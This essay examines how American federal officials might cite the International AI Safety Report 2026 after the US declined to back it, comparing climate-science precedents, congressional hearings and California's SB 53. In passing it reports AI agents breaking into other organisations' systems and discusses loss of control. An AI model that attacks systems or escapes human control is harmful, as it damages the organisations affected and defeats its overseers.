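British officials who cite the Report can say that their own government commissioned it, but American federal officials have no similar support to point to, because the United States declined to back the 2026 edition. Their situation is a good test of whether citing the Report protects officials whose superiors don't endorse it.

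### What the United States refused

On 3 February 2026, the day the edition came out, Bengio confirmed to a reporter that the United States had declined to sign the final version, though it had given feedback on earlier ones. The Commerce Department, which had supplied the American nominee for the previous edition, did not respond to the reporter's inquiry.

The lists of nominees show roughly when this happened. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio named Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department as the American member of the Expert Advisory Panel. That edition came out nine days after Donald Trump's second inauguration, so Khan was almost certainly the Biden administration's choice. By July 2025, the list for the second edition included Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department, so the Trump administration had apparently kept the seat and appointed someone new to it.

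Bengio and his team counted 30 countries on the Panel in October 2025, and the Second Key Update gave the same number in November. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) listed 29, with only the United States missing. If the earlier counts were up to date, the United States left in the two or three months before publication.

"Signing" is an odd word to use, because Panel members only advise and no government approves the text. Bengio may have meant that the US government didn't want its nominee's name printed. It also may not have wanted to be counted among "the governments that have supported its development", a phrase in the disclaimer. Or it may have objected to the role itself, since members were supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries. An administration could let a department lawyer comment privately and still not want that lawyer to promote the result.

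Whatever the word meant, an opponent can tell a congressional committee that the government looked at the Report and refused to put its name to it. The official should admit that this is true. The official can then reply that no other government approved the text either, and that the United States has not publicly disputed any of its findings.

### Why it might have refused

The administration may have disliked the content. It had seen and commented on drafts, so it knew what it was declining to back. But the comments aren't public, and there is no evidence that they concerned loss of control. Any objection could have been to another part of the edition.

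The other obvious explanation is a general retreat from international bodies, which fits the timing better. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI in the week after the 2026 edition came out, and Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel had not yet published anything, so the United States can't have been objecting to its findings.

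At the AI summit in Delhi later that month, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams (2026). The Report doesn't govern anything, but someone who feels this way may not care about the difference between reporting on AI and governing it. Bengio made that difference harder to see when he said in an interview for the launch, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that it was in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement. He was speaking as a researcher and not as Chair, but an administration looking for a reason to leave could easily ignore that.

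A general dislike of such projects doesn't explain everything, though. The United States refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025 but still had a nominee on the Panel in July. Britain didn't sign either, as Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reports, and it continued to house the Report's secretariat. A government can reject a summit's political text and keep supporting a scientific one. Something must have changed in Washington between July and the following February, perhaps only a new instruction to cut back on international commitments.

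The retreat is the more likely explanation, but an official shouldn't present it as known. An official who says that the government rejected the Report's findings, or that it had no problem with them, is going beyond the evidence.

### What Washington has said about AI safety

Vice President JD Vance had signalled the administration's attitude a year before the refusal. At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (the Bletchley Park summit). He added that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

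On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department said the center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and its examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, not loss of control. A day later, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the federal focus appeared to be shifting from safety to security. British ministers had made a similar change when they renamed their own institute in February, but it kept publishing on loss of control.

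The administration never entirely dropped the subject. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, has a section on investing in "interpretability, control, and robustness". It recommends that the Defense Department's research agency lead a programme on these with the renamed center, partly because nobody can fully predict how advanced systems will behave and lives may depend on them. An official could cite the president's own plan when discussing how to keep AI under control, as long as the briefing treated control as an engineering problem. The plan doesn't discuss how likely people are to lose control or what would happen if they did.

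The political tone hardened in late summer 2026, after the breach at Hugging Face, and then changed abruptly. In September, Amodei again called for a slower pace, outside audits and international guardrails. Trump responded by calling AI safety concerns a "hoax" and saying a "high IQ" president was the only guardrail the country needed, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*.

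On 29 September, Trump announced a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) says that the accord includes internal and external reviews of the technology. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force, led by the director of national intelligence, followed five days later. Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members.

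On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

The administration has changed its tone, but it has not adopted the Report's way of thinking. On the day of the accord, Vance was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The United States also has not announced that it will rejoin the Panel.

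The accord also came with a change of vocabulary that could lead people to misquote the Report. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order, signed the same day, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and its title welcomes "The Era of Super Intelligence". A federal official who substitutes the new term in a sentence from the Report will turn a finding about existing AI into one about a hypothetical machine. Quoting the Report's own words and explaining them is safer.

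### California's use of the Report

The clearest American use of the Report comes from a state, California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models and asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, cites the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and follows its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The California report includes loss of control among the malfunctions but doesn't single it out, and it uses the International AI Safety Report mainly to show what kinds of harm a state should think about.

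Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 that September. The legislature credits the California group in its findings, so the Report has an indirect link to an American law that covers loss of control. The law would probably have covered the subject anyway, because the bill Newsom vetoed was also about models causing catastrophic harm.

The two documents also share several authors. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, helped write both full editions of the International AI Safety Report. His co-lead, Scott Singer, helped write the 2026 edition, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three academics in charge of the California report, informally reviewed it. Because of this overlap, critics can easily rebut an official who cites the California report as independent support for the International AI Safety Report. It is better to cite the California report to show that an American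 governor asked for this kind of advice and then signed a law.

New York has its own law on the most advanced models, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It is less clear whether the sponsors drew on the Report, and an official shouldn't assume they did just because the two laws cover similar ground.

California shows that federal disapproval doesn't stop all American officials from using the Report. But the advisers who cited it there answered to a Democratic governor who had requested their work, so they took little risk. A federal employee can't infer much from their example about what would happen in Washington.

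### What members of Congress have used instead

In June 2025, five months after the first full edition of the Report came out, a House committee held a hearing on competition with China. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning about a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. Other members went on to ask serious questions about advanced AI, though an official who fears sounding like science fiction might have expected laughter.

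Other members of Congress have held up books or brought in famous people. In a post titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) say that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026. The book's subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, so his source was at least on the right subject, but it argues for a conclusion the Report doesn't reach.

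Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues from both parties to a private briefing on 16 September 2026. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton is a senior adviser to the Report, but Sanders was offering senators a briefing from him, not the Report itself. Two weeks earlier, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Because the Report is policy-neutral, it would have been an awkward source for the bill.

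That same month, an Anthropic researcher publicly shared fears about AI escaping human control, and lawmakers called for new rules, according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). Working at Anthropic gave him as much authority as any credential could, because the press covers warnings from inside companies that sell AI but not careful summaries of what such researchers have published.

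The Senate came closest to the subject on 30 September, the day after the White House accord, when a Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a discussion dominated by the breach at Hugging Face. The Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear. Hawley said "if you break it, you pay for it", arguing that companies should be liable for damage their systems cause.

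He didn't need the Report for this, because liability depends on what a company's system did and whom it harmed. The senators knew which company and victim were involved, and a campaign group had filed a lawsuit the day before. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead, which the Report's section on loss of control doesn't address.

Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that former employees of AI companies warned the New York City Council on 5 October about losing control of AI, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was. The Report gives no probability for this risk, so a council member could have cited it to ask the witnesses how they had arrived at "more likely than not", and to point out that the companies weren't necessarily being evasive.

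None of these politicians obviously suffered for using a film, a book or a frightened insider. Members of Congress answer to voters and party leaders, who rarely check sources. They can also choose what a hearing is about, as Hawley did. A career employee in the Commerce Department can't count on sources going unchecked and can't choose the subject. It is hard to find a public document in which a federal department or the armed forces rely on the Report for loss-of-control risk. They may rely on it in internal papers, or someone may have decided against citing it, but public documents can't show either.

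### The precedent of climate science

Federal scientists have been in this position before. In June 2017, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. That November, thirteen federal agencies published the *Climate Science Special Report*, the first volume of the Fourth National Climate Assessment. It cited the IPCC throughout and concluded that human activity was "extremely likely" to have been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. This contradicted what several members of the administration had said publicly, but the White House still allowed the report to be published.

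The people who wrote the national climate assessment had protection that no one citing the International AI Safety Report has. A 1990 law requires an assessment at least every four years, so publishing was their job, and anyone who stopped them would have had to explain breaking the law. They could also rely on IPCC summaries that the American government had approved in 2013 and 2014.

Rod Schoonover, an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, had no such mandate and fared worse. In June 2019, he was due to testify to the House Intelligence Committee about climate change and national security. White House officials objected to the science in his written statement, which rested on peer-reviewed research and the work of federal scientists. The bureau wouldn't remove the science, and the White House kept the statement out of the committee's record. Schoonover still testified in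 person, and he resigned the next month.

Nobody had shown that his science was wrong. In one comment on the draft, the National Security Council dismissed the sources as a group, saying that a consensus of peer-reviewed literature "has nothing to do with truth". A better source would not have persuaded a reader who believed that.

Even the legal mandate did not stop the second Trump administration from dismissing, in April 2025, the nearly 400 volunteers who were writing the next national assessment. The law had protected the authors in 2017 because the administration at the time chose to comply with it, or at least didn't care enough to interfere.

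Climate change is an imperfect comparison because it had been a partisan issue in the United States for decades, with a large industry on one side. Republicans disagree with one another about loss of control, as Hawley's hearing showed, and some of the companies involved are asking for oversight. An AI official in 2026 may therefore have more sympathetic superiors than Schoonover did. But peer-reviewed climate science, backed by thirty years of IPCC assessments, couldn't protect Schoonover, and a newer report that no government has approved is unlikely to protect an official any better.

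### Whether the source or the superior matters more

These cases suggest that how well a source protects an official who cites it depends less on its quality than on whether the official's superiors accept it. The Report's history in Washington suggests the same. Its methods hardly changed between the January 2025 and February 2026 editions, and the same Chair led both, but by the second edition an American official could no longer say that someone from the Commerce Department had helped to review it.

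In mid-September 2026, a federal employee who raised loss of control was contradicting the president, who had just called such worries a hoax. By late November, the same employee could quote the president on the need for guardrails, although no new edition of the Report had appeared in between.

The best evidence on the other side is the *Climate Science Special Report*, which got through a hostile administration partly because it followed a demanding procedure and cited sources that were hard to fault. Careless work would have given an official who wanted to block it a respectable excuse. An American official therefore has good reason to quote the International AI Safety Report exactly. Accurate quotation may not be enough to protect the official, but a superior who dislikes the subject will be glad to find a mistake.

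Evidence can also change what superiors are willing to accept, though it seems to work slowly and through events. The administration's tone changed after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and senators were citing those break-ins by name. The break-ins very likely influenced the White House, whereas the Report had described the relevant capabilities months earlier without any visible effect there.

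No public case shows an American official getting into trouble for citing the Report, or escaping trouble because of it, so the claim about superiors rests on the example of climate science and on inference. The claim also applies mainly to people with a boss who can punish them. A state adviser in Sacramento has different superiors, and a senator with a safe seat has hardly any.

The absence of the United States from the Report's backers creates another problem for Americans who want to cite it. In June 2026, officials and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the 2026 edition. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes speakers who wanted countries like Canada to build an authority over AI companies separate from both the United States and China. One said that people at the leading American laboratories doubted their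 own government was a "reliable, good-faith actor". An official in Washington who praises the Report could appear to be siding with these speakers, even though the Report contains none of these views.

A federal official should therefore begin with American sources. The AI Action Plan shows that the administration wants research on controlling AI, and the president's remark in November shows that he accepts the need for some guardrails. Neither explains what loss of control is or what researchers know about it, so the Report can come after them, for the definition and the evidence. The usual line about nominees from 29 countries is a poor choice here, because the first question will be whether the United States was one of them. A version for an American reader might be:

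Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped write the International AI Safety Report 2026, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed drafts. The US government commented on drafts but did not back the final version.

The second sentence is uncomfortable, but an official who leaves it out is relying on nobody in the room knowing that the government declined to back the Report. The first sentence also needs some care, since the researchers weren't speaking for their universities.

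An official would be mistaken to cite the January 2025 edition instead because it has an American nominee. Its evidence is almost two years old, and the nominee dates from the previous administration. Under the current administration, that link could do the official more harm than citing an edition with no American nominee.
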